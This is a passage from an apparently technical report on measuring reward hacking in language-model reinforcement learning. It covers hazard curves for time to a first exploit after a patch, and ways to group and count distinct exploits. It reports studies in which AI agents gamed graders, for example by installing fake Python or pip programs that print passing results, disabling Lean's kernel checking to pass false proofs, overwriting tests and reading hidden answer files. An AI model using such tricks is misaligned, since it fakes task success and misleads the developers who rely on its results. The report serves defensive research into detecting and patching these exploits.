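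Lyu and colleagues let x be the logarithm of exposure, where exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. The hazard ratio for x was 10.5, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 58.8, so doubling the exposure multiplies the hazard by about five. If the hazard were constant over time and proportional to exposure, doubling the exposure would only double the hazard, and the ratio would be 2.7, which is below the whole interval. A hazard that rises as rewards accumulate would explain the difference. The interval is wide because the estimate uses only 12 first events from 33 runs.

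Developers who record what happened at every step can also use ordinary logistic regression. Each step of each run becomes a row, marked 1 if the first new exploit appeared at that step and 0 if it did not. The invented runs would make 1,920 rows, six of them marked 1. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) applies this method to language models that must wait for a larger reward, where the event is the minute at which a model gives in.

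#### Estimating a very small chance

Developers need to know p to use the sampling formula before training, but ordinary sampling is poor at measuring very small values. Lyu and colleagues sampled each starting model 4,000 times. If an exploit never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as 0.075% at 95% confidence. At that rate, with 256 rollouts per step and a judge that always accepts the exploit, the median wait is under four steps. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 samples without the exploit, roughly four times the number of rollouts in one of their 300-step runs.

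In a separate experiment, EleutherAI tried to estimate such small rates with fewer samples by using importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the donor, on questions paired directly with exploiting solutions. The donor then wrote reasoning that often led to exploits. The researchers gave the opening words of this reasoning to the original model and let it continue. They weighted each resulting exploit by the original model's probability of writing that opening, divided by the donor's probability of writing it.

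EleutherAI tested the estimates by measuring the actual exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20b at several points during fine-tuning, with up to 64 attempts per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were too low by factors of several hundred to about 100,000. At checkpoint 1, the measured rate implies a median wait of about nine steps with 256 rollouts, while the estimated rate implies about 900,000. The measured rate is rough because only two exploits appeared in about 10,000 attempts, but this cannot explain the gap. The later estimate of 140% is impossible for a probability and shows how heavily the method depends on a few samples with very large weights.

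EleutherAI traced the early failures to the way exploits first arise. Of the 56 exploits it examined at checkpoint 15, 62.5% came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At checkpoint 44, the share was only 16.7% of 192 exploits. Most early exploits arose by accident from honest reasoning, so openings that planned an exploit did not match the reasoning that usually led to one.

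The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, it separated all six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10% from all ten in which it did not. But most of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made the task easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies examples, not reinforcement learning. For now, developers might be able to use the method to detect a rising hazard, but they cannot use it to calculate a waiting time.

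### Runs that may never exploit

The usual survival curve falls towards zero if one waits long enough. Some runs may never exploit at all, and then the curve levels off. If c is the share of such runs and S₁(t) is the survival function of the others, the whole group follows:

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S₁(t)

Developers can lower the curve's final level by making fewer runs vulnerable, or delay its fall by making exploits appear later in the vulnerable runs. The median time to first exploit can't distinguish these effects.

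Countdown-Code, a number-puzzle environment from Khalifa and colleagues, shows how much c can change. Only two of the eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit it through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to contain exploits. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, exploits generally appeared within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak exploit rates of 80% to 90%, but Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

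A small amount of contaminated data therefore made several apparently safe models vulnerable. The number counted as vulnerable depends on the threshold, since the two models below 20% exploited the environment but would have no onset under a 50% threshold. The experiment also compares different models, so it is weaker evidence about how often repeated runs of one model would stay free of exploits.

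Nobody can directly observe that a run would never exploit. In the invented data, the curve stays at 0.36 from step 220 to step 400, but this apparent plateau is based on only three runs and 540 run-steps. At the late rate of 1.9 exploits per 1,000 run-steps, three such runs would all go without an exploit about 36% of the time. When half the sample in a test is still alive after 1,000 days, Kaplan and Meier advise reporting survival at 1,000 days and making no claim about survival forever.

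EleutherAI had the same difficulty with its Qwen 3 models. In one run, the gap between the exploitable score and the secure score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. A longer run might have reached onset or stalled.

More data on the mechanism can help where longer runs are too expensive. In 13 of Lyu and colleagues' 21 runs on hard problems with planted exploits, at least one exploit had an exposure of 1.92 or more, measured before training. An exploit took hold within 300 steps in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight. They set the 1.92 threshold using 12 of the 21 runs and tested it on the other nine, which used three held-out judges. It correctly predicted whether an exploit would take hold in eight of those nine.

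### Competing exploits and repeated patches

Several exploit families may be available in one environment, and the first to take hold can hide the others. In the invented runs, family A came first three times, B twice and C once. Treating every run in which A or C came first as censored gives a misleading estimate of how often B would appear, as the table shows.

| Family | Chance of coming first by step 400 | Estimate with other families censored |
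|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The last column adds up to more than 64%, the share of runs with any new exploit by step 400 according to the survival curve. Its figures show how often each family would appear if developers removed the other families and nothing else changed. This interpretation is correct only if the families don't affect each other.

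Lyu and colleagues found that once one exploit takes over, it fills most of the rollouts and crowds out the rest. In the main experiment, ten exploits on hard problems had enough exposure to take hold but never did. In nine of those cases, another exploit with higher exposure took hold in the same run. For the Cox model, the researchers therefore estimated a separate hazard for each exploit family and stopped counting a family as at risk when another took hold.

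Measuring a separate hazard for each exploit family helps in planning a patch. Before any exploit takes over, the total hazard is roughly the sum of the family hazards, so a perfect patch should subtract one of them. Lyu and colleagues tested a forecast of this kind in four runs in which they blocked one exploit by rule and started training again. Forecasts based on exposure correctly identified the next exploit to take hold in three runs. The predicted steps were 55, 61 and 66, and the exploits took hold at steps 60, 80 and 50 respectively. In the fourth run, the exploit ranked third took hold instead. The judge accepted the predicted exploit only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% acceptance rate for the starting model's answers overall, so training did little to reinforce it.

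When developers patch several times in one run, they can reset the clock to zero after each patch. If a run has new exploits at steps 90 and 250, each patched immediately, and ends at step 400, it provides intervals of 90 and 160 steps and a censored interval of 150 steps. Developers can draw separate survival curves for the time after the first patch, after the second, and so on.

These intervals are not independent, because they come from the same model and environment. A run with an exploit every 20 steps contributes 20 intervals in 400 steps, while a clean run contributes one, so pooling all the intervals gives most of the weight to the worst runs. To calculate a valid margin of error, developers should resample whole runs, not single intervals. They also need to record persistence separately, since an old exploit that still works after its patch would otherwise look like a new one with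 a waiting time of zero.

Under ideal conditions, the intervals between successive exploits should lengthen. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers N possible attacks, all equally likely to turn up, and assumes that repairs create no new flaws. If k of the attacks still work, each sample finds one with probability k/N, so the average wait is N/k samples. With ten attacks, the average wait is one sample for the first and ten for the last, and finding all ten takes about 29 samples on average. If the intervals don't lengthen in training, at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong, or the model being trained is getting better at finding flaws.

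#### After a first exploit

The first exploit may change the hazard of the next. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured both the time to a first exploit and the rate of exploits afterwards in Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games. They gave the models a small file system and hid the solution to each game in it. Opening the hidden file counted as an exploit, so no person or language model had to judge whether one had occurred.

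Each model played ten rounds of the word-guessing game Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. The researchers ran 20 of these sequences for each of three models (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never exploited the game in this setting. The three that did often played several rounds before first opening the file. After that, they almost always opened it again, at a much higher rate than their overall averages.

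Roth and colleagues call this addictive, but part of the effect could arise without any change in the model. If half of the sequences exploited every game and half exploited none, the overall rate would be 50% and the rate after a first exploit would be 100%. However, they also found that models often started exploiting only after several games, which suggests a real change within sequences. An obvious explanation is that the model remembered where the file was after its first exploit.

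These games each took place within one context, and the models' weights never changed. They are evidence that a raised hazard after a first exploit can be measured, but the mechanism differs in training, where the reward makes the exploit itself more likely. When developers reopen an old flaw, a model may also exploit it faster than it did the first time, which is covered in the section "Whether a patch removes the exploit or only suppresses it".

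The hazard might also change during training because the tasks get harder. When the researchers made Wordle and two other puzzles from the same set of games harder, most models exploited them more often. A rise in the hazard at step 200 could therefore mean only that the training schedule has reached harder tasks.

### The problem of too few runs

The most serious objection to hazard curves is that they need many exploits, and training runs are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled hazard (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about 66 events across two equal groups. If six runs in ten produce an event, as in the invented data, that takes about 110 runs. With six events, they could reliably detect only a tenfold or larger difference.

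A team with ten runs therefore gets a very uncertain curve. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.68 for the final survival estimate of 0.36. Ten clean runs are also weak evidence that new exploits are rare in a patched environment. If the chance of a new exploit were 26% per run, all ten runs would still be clean about 5% of the time. It takes 59 clean runs to rule out a chance above 5% per run with the same confidence.

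Lyu and colleagues kept to this limit, fitting a Cox model only where they had at least ten events for each condition under study. The 12 first events in the 33 runs met the rule, but the seven events in their 24 core runs did not.

One option is to pool results from different patches and environments. A stratified Cox model gives each environment its own baseline hazard over time and estimates only a hazard ratio shared by all environments, such as the effect of a larger batch. Ten environments with seven events each could then supply the 70 events that no single environment has. The estimate will be misleading if the ratio differs between environments, and the pooled analysis doesn't produce a hazard curve for any individual environment.

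Teams with little data can also start from an informed guess. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) does this for attacks on an organisation's software, starting with experts' estimates and adjusting them as the organisation's own incidents accumulate. In training, earlier environments could provide the starting estimate. The first few results would then depend heavily on that estimate, so developers should report it.

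Branching from checkpoints avoids repeating early training. Developers save the weights at the moment of the patch and resume from them many times with different seeds. Every branch tests the same patched model, which suits a team that wants to know about the model it has. But the branches share a history, so they provide less evidence about the training recipe in general. The 33 runs in Lyu and colleagues' main experiment with planted exploits came from only three starting models. When they counted starting models instead of runs and added six from a later test, they had nine independent cases, and exposure predicted the winner in all nine.

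Small models make large numbers of runs affordable. Prime Intellect reports that an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes, so 110 runs at that price would cost about $70. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* includes 600 runs of small agents, with 15 seeds for each combination of five environments and eight reward designs. It found that exploitation was less common when rewards were frequent and when they closely matched the true goal. Ten runs would probably be too few to detect such differences.

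A small model's hazard may differ from a large one's. In another experiment, Prime Intellect told models that they could optimise for any scoring pattern. The 1-billion-parameter model began using the secretly rewarded word at step 51, earlier than without the instruction, but a 3-billion-parameter model did not do so within 100 steps. Each result appears to come from a single run, so chance could explain the difference. The safest use of small models is to find the rough shape of the hazard and choose which conditions to test in a few expensive runs.

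### Precedents outside training on exploits

Nobody appears to have published a hazard curve for new exploits after a patch during language model training. Lyu and colleagues come closest, with a hazard model of exploits in training and four runs in which they blocked an exploit by rule, but four runs are too few for a curve. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* plots the survival of loopholes over five rounds of shared patches, not the time each run takes to reach its first new exploit.

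The statistical methods are easy to apply to training. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses Kaplan-Meier curves and Cox models to study fine-tuning. The event it measures is the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) in which a model gives the right identifier for a biological term. In one experiment, the share of terms learned levelled off at 71.9% by epoch 20. The lack of similar curves for exploits is therefore more likely due to a shortage of repeated runs than to a problem with the method.

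Software security has more data on the related question of how soon someone else finds a flaw that one party already knows about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a secret stock of vulnerabilities within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, found that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are discovered independently at least twice within a year. Converted to hazards, the estimate in *Taking Stock* is about three to four times the RAND estimate.

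Much of the difference comes from what each team could observe. Ablon and Bogart studied about 200 vulnerabilities that a private group had found, kept secret and turned into working exploits. They could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so they missed any that outsiders also kept secret. The group may also have favoured flaws that others were unlikely to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities reported in products such as web browsers and Android, where many people search the same code, often for payment.

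Two training teams could also report different hazards for the same environment. A team with a weak monitor would miss exploits, and a team that patched only obscure flaws would see few of them found again. Either team would report a lower hazard even though its environment was no safer.

Herr, Schneier and Morris also found that the rediscovery rate changed with time. For Android, others had rediscovered 13.9% of vulnerabilities after 60 days and 20% after 90, but only slightly more than 21% after 120. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* offers both a constant hazard and one that declines as a vulnerability ages. Age may matter less in training, where the model searching for flaws improves as training continues.

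Measuring time in days or in releases can also give quite different results for repairs to real software. *P2Patch* (2026) tracks gaps that official security fixes left open, from the fix until a later change closed them. Some were still open in August 2026, so their survival times are censored. In one program, AntiSamy, a later change closed the gap only 13 days after the incomplete fix, but two releases had carried the flaw to users in that time.

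## Counting and grouping distinct exploits

A patch usually closes one flaw, so its value depends on how many others the model can reach. Suppose exploits take hold at about step 90 in two environments, each with ten runs. In the first, all ten runs exploit the same flaw. In the second, they exploit six different flaws between them, so the developers already have six repairs to make. The survival curves look alike, so neither the time to first exploit nor the hazard distinguishes the two environments.

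Repeating the same training can also leave exploits undiscovered. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26, hoping to find its weaknesses. Twenty ordinary runs with different seeds produced only two strategies, a snapshot from the left (nine runs) and a backhand from the right (eleven). The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for strategies that earlier agents had found. This produced the same two strategies and eight more. When they first tried the method, six of the strategies it found matched exploits human testers had already discovered.

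Withholding the reward works like a perfect patch for the later agents. A developer who patched the first two strategies could therefore have faced eight more, although none of the eight appeared in the twenty ordinary runs. The company did not say which of the ten strategies it considers exploits, so some may be good play. The agents were also small networks trained from scratch, which may explore differently from a language model.

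Language models can also use several exploits in a single attempt. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied 456 human-labelled attempts by AI agents at three public benchmarks. Of the 314 attempts that contained reward hacking, 80 contained more than one independent exploit, so recording only the first exploit in each attempt would leave out the others.

### Terminal Wrench

The largest public collection of environments with known exploits is Terminal Wrench, released in April 2026. To build it, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, 2026) took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks that test agents at the command line and gave them to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They prompted the models to find shortcuts that would pass the tests without solving the task. The models could not read the scoring program.

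Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, another language model judged 3,632 (75%) to be exploits and the rest honest solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed exploit and found no false positives. Even if those 49 were a random sample, up to about 6% of all such environments could still be false positives.

The April release listed 331 hackable environments, but Zhong and colleagues list 323, or 16% of the tasks. After they removed duplicates from overlapping sources, 238 came from a collection called SETA and 85 from the Terminal-Bench family. Removing duplicates probably explains the lower total, since the number of exploiting attempts stayed at 3,632, as it would if the researchers had merged copies of the same task. However, the SETA count also fell, from 241 to 238, and the paper gives no separate reason for that.

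None of these figures is a count of distinct exploits. There are about 11 exploiting attempts per environment, and some may use the same trick. In SETA task 1219, the agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. Checking that the reporting program is genuine stops only the last of these. Elsewhere in the paper, the three exploits for this task are described as a fake program, overwritten test files and hard-coded output. Both lists have three exploits, but the descriptions don't match, which makes it hard to group exploits by description alone.

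Terminal Wrench prompted models to find exploits, so it shows what capable models can find when they look for flaws, but not what they would find in training. In training, a model must first find an exploit without being prompted to, and the exploit must then earn enough reward to spread.

### Deciding whether two exploits are the same

The number of distinct exploits depends on how they are grouped. A category such as "copies the answer" would count the GitHub downloads in the OpenSWE tasks and the earlier copying from the local history as one exploit, but the developers needed a separate patch for each.

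#### Hand-made categories

Researchers can write a list of categories in advance and assign each exploit to one of them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks in which models use tools over several steps, has fixed rules for sorting logged events into primary and secondary categories. Lyu and colleagues used a fixed list of 14 exploit families. Every ten training steps, their model answered 100 test problems twice. For each family, they recorded the share of the 200 answers that used the exploit, were wrong and still passed the judge. This gives a separate curve for each family, and other researchers can repeat the count exactly.

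A fixed list of categories doesn't cover exploits that nobody expected. Zheng and colleagues tried to identify the condition that made each exploit possible, and 43% of the conditions fitted none of their categories. About half of these cases were attempts that relied on something the scoring program ignored. In another fifth, the scoring program loaded the agent's file in a way that let code inside it run, a pattern that was missing from the list. Filing these under "other" would have hidden a common exploit family.

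Broad categories also group together exploits that need different fixes. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 3, Zheng and colleagues' automatic scanner found the right category for 80% of the steps in known exploits, but the specific channel for only 43%. In nearly half of the steps where it got the category right, it therefore missed the channel the agent had used.

Some exploits belong to two categories. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 110 exploits began with one flaw and reached the reward through another, and in 106 of them the two flaws were in different categories. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* sorts loopholes into ten types, but six of its 20 artificial rule systems combine two types, so counting by type gives 26 loopholes for 20 systems.

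The result also depends on what the categories describe. *ASPIRE* (2026), which covers attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, sorts each vulnerability by its consequence, the method of attack and where the attacker put the instructions. A set of attacks could use many different methods and still all lead to stolen passwords.

Automatic rules based on categories can split exploits too finely. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same vulnerable computer and counted every different sequence of attack phases as a strategy. GPT-4o-mini had 98 strategies in 100 runs, compared with 28 for Claude. But GPT-4o-mini also took more steps, and each extra step is another chance for two sequences to differ, so the count partly measures the length of the attacks.

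#### A language model's judgement

A language model can compare two descriptions and decide whether they involve the same flaw, without a list of categories. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tested such a judge on 100 pairs, each consisting of a strategy from a trained model and a real amendment that had closed a loophole. Two people labelled every pair and agreed on 83%, and a third person settled the rest. The judge agreed with the final label on 93 pairs, so its error rate was probably no higher than the rate at which the two people disagreed.

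The judge reported a false match in three pairs. For example, it matched a plan to remove pre-ticked consent boxes with a rule that bans them, although the plan obeys the rule. It missed a real match in four other pairs. In one, it did not connect a strategy that used only 19-seat aircraft with an amendment that closed an exemption for aircraft with fewer than 30 seats.

A small error rate on pairs of exploits can cause a large error in the number of families. Suppose there are two families of ten exploits each, which gives 100 cross-family pairs. If the judge wrongly matches 1% of such pairs, independently, there is a 63% chance of at least one false match. If developers group all exploits that are linked by matches, directly or through other exploits, one false match merges the two families. They could avoid this by requiring every pair in a group to match, but then one missed match splits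 a family.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of attempts. Comparing every pair of exploiting attempts in Terminal Wrench would take about 6.6 million judgements, so researchers would probably compare only attempts at the same task.

#### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a piece of code, with similar texts getting similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

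similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* discarded any strategy whose similarity to one already kept was above 0.9. This method is fast, but the result can depend on which strategy comes first.

Embeddings depend on wording as well as on the underlying scheme. The same paper includes 20 artificial rule systems, each with a second version that has the same rules and loophole but is set in an invented world, such as a magical academy. An embedding would probably place the two versions of an exploit far apart. These pairs would be a useful test of any clustering method, since the correct grouping is known.

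Comparing code is likely to group distinct exploits together when the programs are short. Zhong and colleagues' collection of known exploits includes fake versions of Python and of pip, which installs Python software. Both print invented test results, so their code may look very similar. But the fake pip corrupts the testing software just after installing it, while the fake Python intercepts the command that starts the tests, so a check that catches one may not catch the other.

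With any embedding, the number of clusters depends on the maximum distance at which two exploits count as the same. Suppose six exploits lie on a line at positions 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.60. Neighbours join the same cluster if the gap between them is at most the chosen distance.

| Chosen distance | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6 |
| 0.06 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 1 |

Developers can report the number of clusters over a range of distances instead of choosing one distance. Here, the number stays at three from a distance of 0.07 to just under 0.18, a wider range than for two, four, five or six. Three is therefore a more reasonable answer than the others, but this does not prove that three patches would be enough.

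On advice from the game's developers, Fuchs and colleagues counted two shots of the same type as one strategy if their positions were within 2 metres of each other. They suggest 4 metres for a tester who wants fewer strategies, which would leave room on the ice for only about a quarter as many of each shot type. A tester can easily judge whether a physical distance of 2 metres is sensible, but it is hard to say what a similarity of 0.9 means for an exploit. However, the rule doesn't account for how the player reached the position, so two quite different approaches that end in the same shot would count as one.

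#### One patch for both

The most direct way to count how many repairs are needed is to treat two exploits as the same when one patch stops both. Developers can test this by saving each exploit and replaying it after each patch. While alternating attacks and repairs (see "What repeated rounds of patching show"), Zhong and colleagues similarly generated one set of attacks and scored it against every version of the patched tests. Developers also need to replay honest solutions, because a patch that rejects everything would put all exploits in a single family.

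Grouping exploits by the patch that prevents them merges too many when the patch is broad. Zheng and colleagues found that running the scoring program in an environment separate from the agent's would have removed 82% to 95% of the exposed task packages in each of four categories, including reading hidden answers and tampering with trusted files. Grouping by that patch would put most of these very different exploits in one family.

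A narrow patch can split similar exploits into separate families. In one task that Zheng and colleagues describe, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent used the debug.skipKernelTC setting to switch off part of the checking and submitted a false proof. Rejecting that setting would stop this exploit, but an exploit that used another harmful setting would then count as a new family. A rule that the agent's files may not change the checker's configuration would block both.

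Exploits that use several flaws in sequence are especially hard to group. Zheng and colleagues found 24 transitions from control of trusted files to a forged reward, and 21 from control of trusted files to a scoring program that passes work when something goes wrong. Protecting the trusted files may stop both kinds of exploit, whereas repairing only the later flaws takes at least two patches.

The test can also give different results depending on which exploit's patch is used. In the C compiler environment that Zarov and colleagues audited, changing variable names stopped a table of exact programs but not a table that ignored variable names. Rewriting constants in the programs defeated almost all of the second table, and would also stop the first. Developers could count two exploits as the same only if each one's patch stops the other, which would make these two distinct.

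This is still the best of the four rules for planning repairs, because it counts work that developers have to do. The count is only meaningful if the developers publish the patches with it. Categories and embeddings are more useful for a first sort, before anyone has written a patch.

### A precedent in fuzz testing

Software testers have faced the same problem for years in fuzz testing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that crash it. Many of these crashes come from the same bug, so testers use automatic rules to keep only "unique" crashes.

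Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked two of these rules by finding which repair stopped each crash. They ran the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast on an old version of cxxfilt, a program that decodes names in C++ code. They built 812 versions of the program from its development history and replayed all 57,142 crashing inputs on each. They also inspected the repairs by hand and split one that had fixed five bugs at once.

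Nine bugs accounted for almost all of the crashing inputs. AFL treats a crash as unique if the input takes a sufficiently different path through the code. By that rule there were about 57,000 unique crashes, more than 6,000 per bug. Part of the excess arose because AFL applied its rule to each trial separately, so similar crashes from different trials could each count as unique.

Stack hashing, which groups crashes by the functions that were running at the time, did much better, but it still produced 595 groups for nine bugs, 66 times too many. About 16% of the groups also mixed crashes from more than one bug. One bug appeared only in these mixed groups, so a tester who relied on stack hashes could have missed it.

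These errors affected the comparison between fuzzers. AFLFast found many more unique crashes than AFL, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 10⁻¹⁰). It found only slightly more bugs per trial, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066). Similarly, two training environments could look very different if one simply led the model to write its exploits in more varied forms.

The detailed check covered only one program, but *FirmReBugger* (2026) reports that automatic rules for grouping crashes still tend to overcount bugs and sometimes merge different ones. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes a partial remedy in which some tools calculate two hashes for each crash, a coarse one from function names alone and a fine one that also includes line numbers. Researchers could likewise report two counts of exploits, one grouped by broad category and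 the other by patch.

Klees and colleagues also found that some bugs appeared far more often than others. Three of the nine appeared in every trial, while one accounted for only two of the 57,142 inputs, and no trial turned up all nine.

### Estimating the families not yet seen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited sample. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to fuzz testing, and the same formulas work for exploits if we treat each family as a species. In the ten invented runs from the first section, the first new exploits are a sample of six, three from family A, two from B and one from C.

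The simplest measure is richness, the total number of families. The sample contains three, so the true richness is at least three.

The effective number of families also considers how evenly the exploits are spread. If pᵢ is the share of exploits in family i, the Shannon entropy H and the effective number are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number = e^H

With shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the effective number is 2.75, so the sample is as varied as one with 2.75 equally common families. *Species sorting and mass effect along forest succession*, a study of amphibians, uses this measure and 1/Σpᵢ², which gives less weight to rare species and would be 2.57 here. *ASPIRE* uses the related Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σpᵢ², which is the chance that two exploits drawn at random belong to different families. It equals 0.61 in the invented data.

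Good-Turing coverage estimates the chance that the next exploit will come from a family already seen. It uses the sample size n and the number of families seen exactly once, f₁:

coverage = 1 − f₁/n

Only family C appeared once, so the coverage is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The families seen so far account for an estimated 83% of exploits, but they may be a much smaller share of all families, because dozens of unseen ones could make up the remaining 17% of exploits.

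The Chao1 estimate adds a guess about unseen families. It also uses f₂, the number of families seen exactly twice:

Chao1 = families seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

The idea is that common families would appear in almost any sample, so the rare ones contain most of the information about what is missing. In the invented data, f₁ and f₂ are both 1, and the estimate is 3.5. Böhme gives a version that multiplies the added term by (n − 1)/n, which lowers the result to 3.42. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* also gives a bias-corrected version:

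families seen + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

This gives exactly 3. According to the review, its derivation assumes, among other things, that all species are equally likely to turn up, which is often untrue. Chao1 is designed as a lower bound, so with an estimate of 3.5 the total could still be more than four.

#### Why six exploits are too few

A family that accounts for 10% of first exploits would be absent from a sample of six about 53% of the time. With 95% confidence, six exploits can only rule out an unseen family with a share above 39%. The true number of families could therefore be far larger than any of these estimates.

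With so few exploits, one grouping decision can also change the result completely. The table below shows the result if developers merge families B and C, or treat the two exploits in B as distinct.

| Grouping | Families seen | Effective number | Coverage | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C merged | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Original families | 3 | 2.75 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| B split in two | 4 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 7 |

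Splitting one family doubles the Chao1 estimate because it creates two more families that appear only once. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* discusses the same problem in biology, where errors in reading DNA can create false species that appear once. More runs would make the estimate less sensitive to a single grouping decision, but a rule that regularly splits exploits too finely would keep adding false families.

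#### Why learning breaks the formulas

The formulas assume that draws are independent and that the chance of finding each family stays the same. Separate runs from the same checkpoint can meet these conditions if they use the same settings and different seeds. Rollouts within one run violate them, because rewarding an exploit makes it more likely to appear again. A trick seen once at step 40 may appear thousands of times by step 100. It then no longer counts towards f₁, so the estimated coverage rises even though the model has not explored more widely.

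Böhme tested the methods with the fuzzer AFL, which also adapts to what it finds, in ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on. Böhme attributes this to the fuzzer making fewer discoveries over time, so that its search changes less and less. There is less reason to expect such stability in reinforcement learning, where the chances of seeing each exploit can shift sharply once one begins to spread, and again when developers patch it.

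The hockey experiment shows how misleading the estimates can be after a patch. The twenty ordinary runs found one strategy nine times and another eleven times. No strategy appeared only once, so the coverage is 1 and the Chao1 estimate is 2. These estimates may be good forecasts for another ordinary run, but they leave out the eight strategies that appeared when the first two stopped earning reward.

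Developers can get independent draws by freezing the model after a patch and sampling many rollouts from it. The formulas then apply to exploits at that checkpoint, but they cannot predict which exploits the model will learn once training resumes.

### What the counts leave out

A count gives the same weight to harmless and dangerous exploits, but ten ways of reading an answer file may matter less than one way of escaping from the sandbox. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* therefore scores severity separately, on a scale from 1 to 4. A severity score is useful only if the exploit would work. For historical regulations, an evolutionary search without training produced strategies that were more severe on average than those from reinforcement learning (2.95 against 1.93) but less feasible (1.91 against 2.80), and the researchers attribute the severity to invented details.

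The number of families also does not measure how quickly exploits appear or how many runs they appear in. Three families that appear within 60 steps leave developers much less time to respond than three that appear over 400 steps, but the count is the same. An exploit that takes hold in every run counts no more than one that takes hold in a single run out of ten.

Finally, the count tends to rise with the effort spent searching. Böhme describes a formula for extrapolating the number of species in a larger sample. For the invented data, it predicts 3.4 families after six more exploits, or about ten more runs. An environment tested with twenty runs can therefore appear to have more flaws than one tested with ten, so a fair comparison needs equal effort (see "Comparing results across environments"). The search method also affects the count. In the hockey game, ten agents trained in sequence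 found five times as many strategies as twenty agents that all earned the ordinary reward.

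## When a new exploit has begun, and whether it is new

The time to first exploit, the hazard and the number of distinct exploits all depend on what counts as a new exploit. Two teams with identical training records can report different results if one dates an exploit from the model's first attempt and the other from the point when half of all rollouts are exploits. They may also disagree about whether an exploit is new or an old one in another form.

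### Four possible starting points

Developers could say an exploit has begun as early as the first attempt, even if it fails. They could instead wait for discovery, when the exploit first earns reward. They could also wait until the share of exploiting rollouts passes a threshold in a single step, or until it stays above the threshold for several checks in a row.

Exploit attempts can be common even when rewarded exploits are rare. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on very long software tasks. In 13.8% of 1,300 trials, the agent took an action that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work that clearly bypassed the checks. The defences caught all 132 of these submissions, so none earned a reward. Attempts therefore occurred in about one of every seven trials, while the absence of rewarded exploits puts their rate below about 0.23% per trial with 95% confidence.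 This limit covers only exploits that leave traces, since the audit could not detect any others.

Rewarded exploits matter most in training, because reward makes an exploit more common. But attempts can give an earlier warning. In one experiment in *Steering RL Training*, the researchers removed every rewarded exploit from the updates of a model learning to solve LeetCode puzzles. Attempts to overwrite the tests still became more common, and the trained model exploited the loophole in 0.9% of its answers, up from about 0%.

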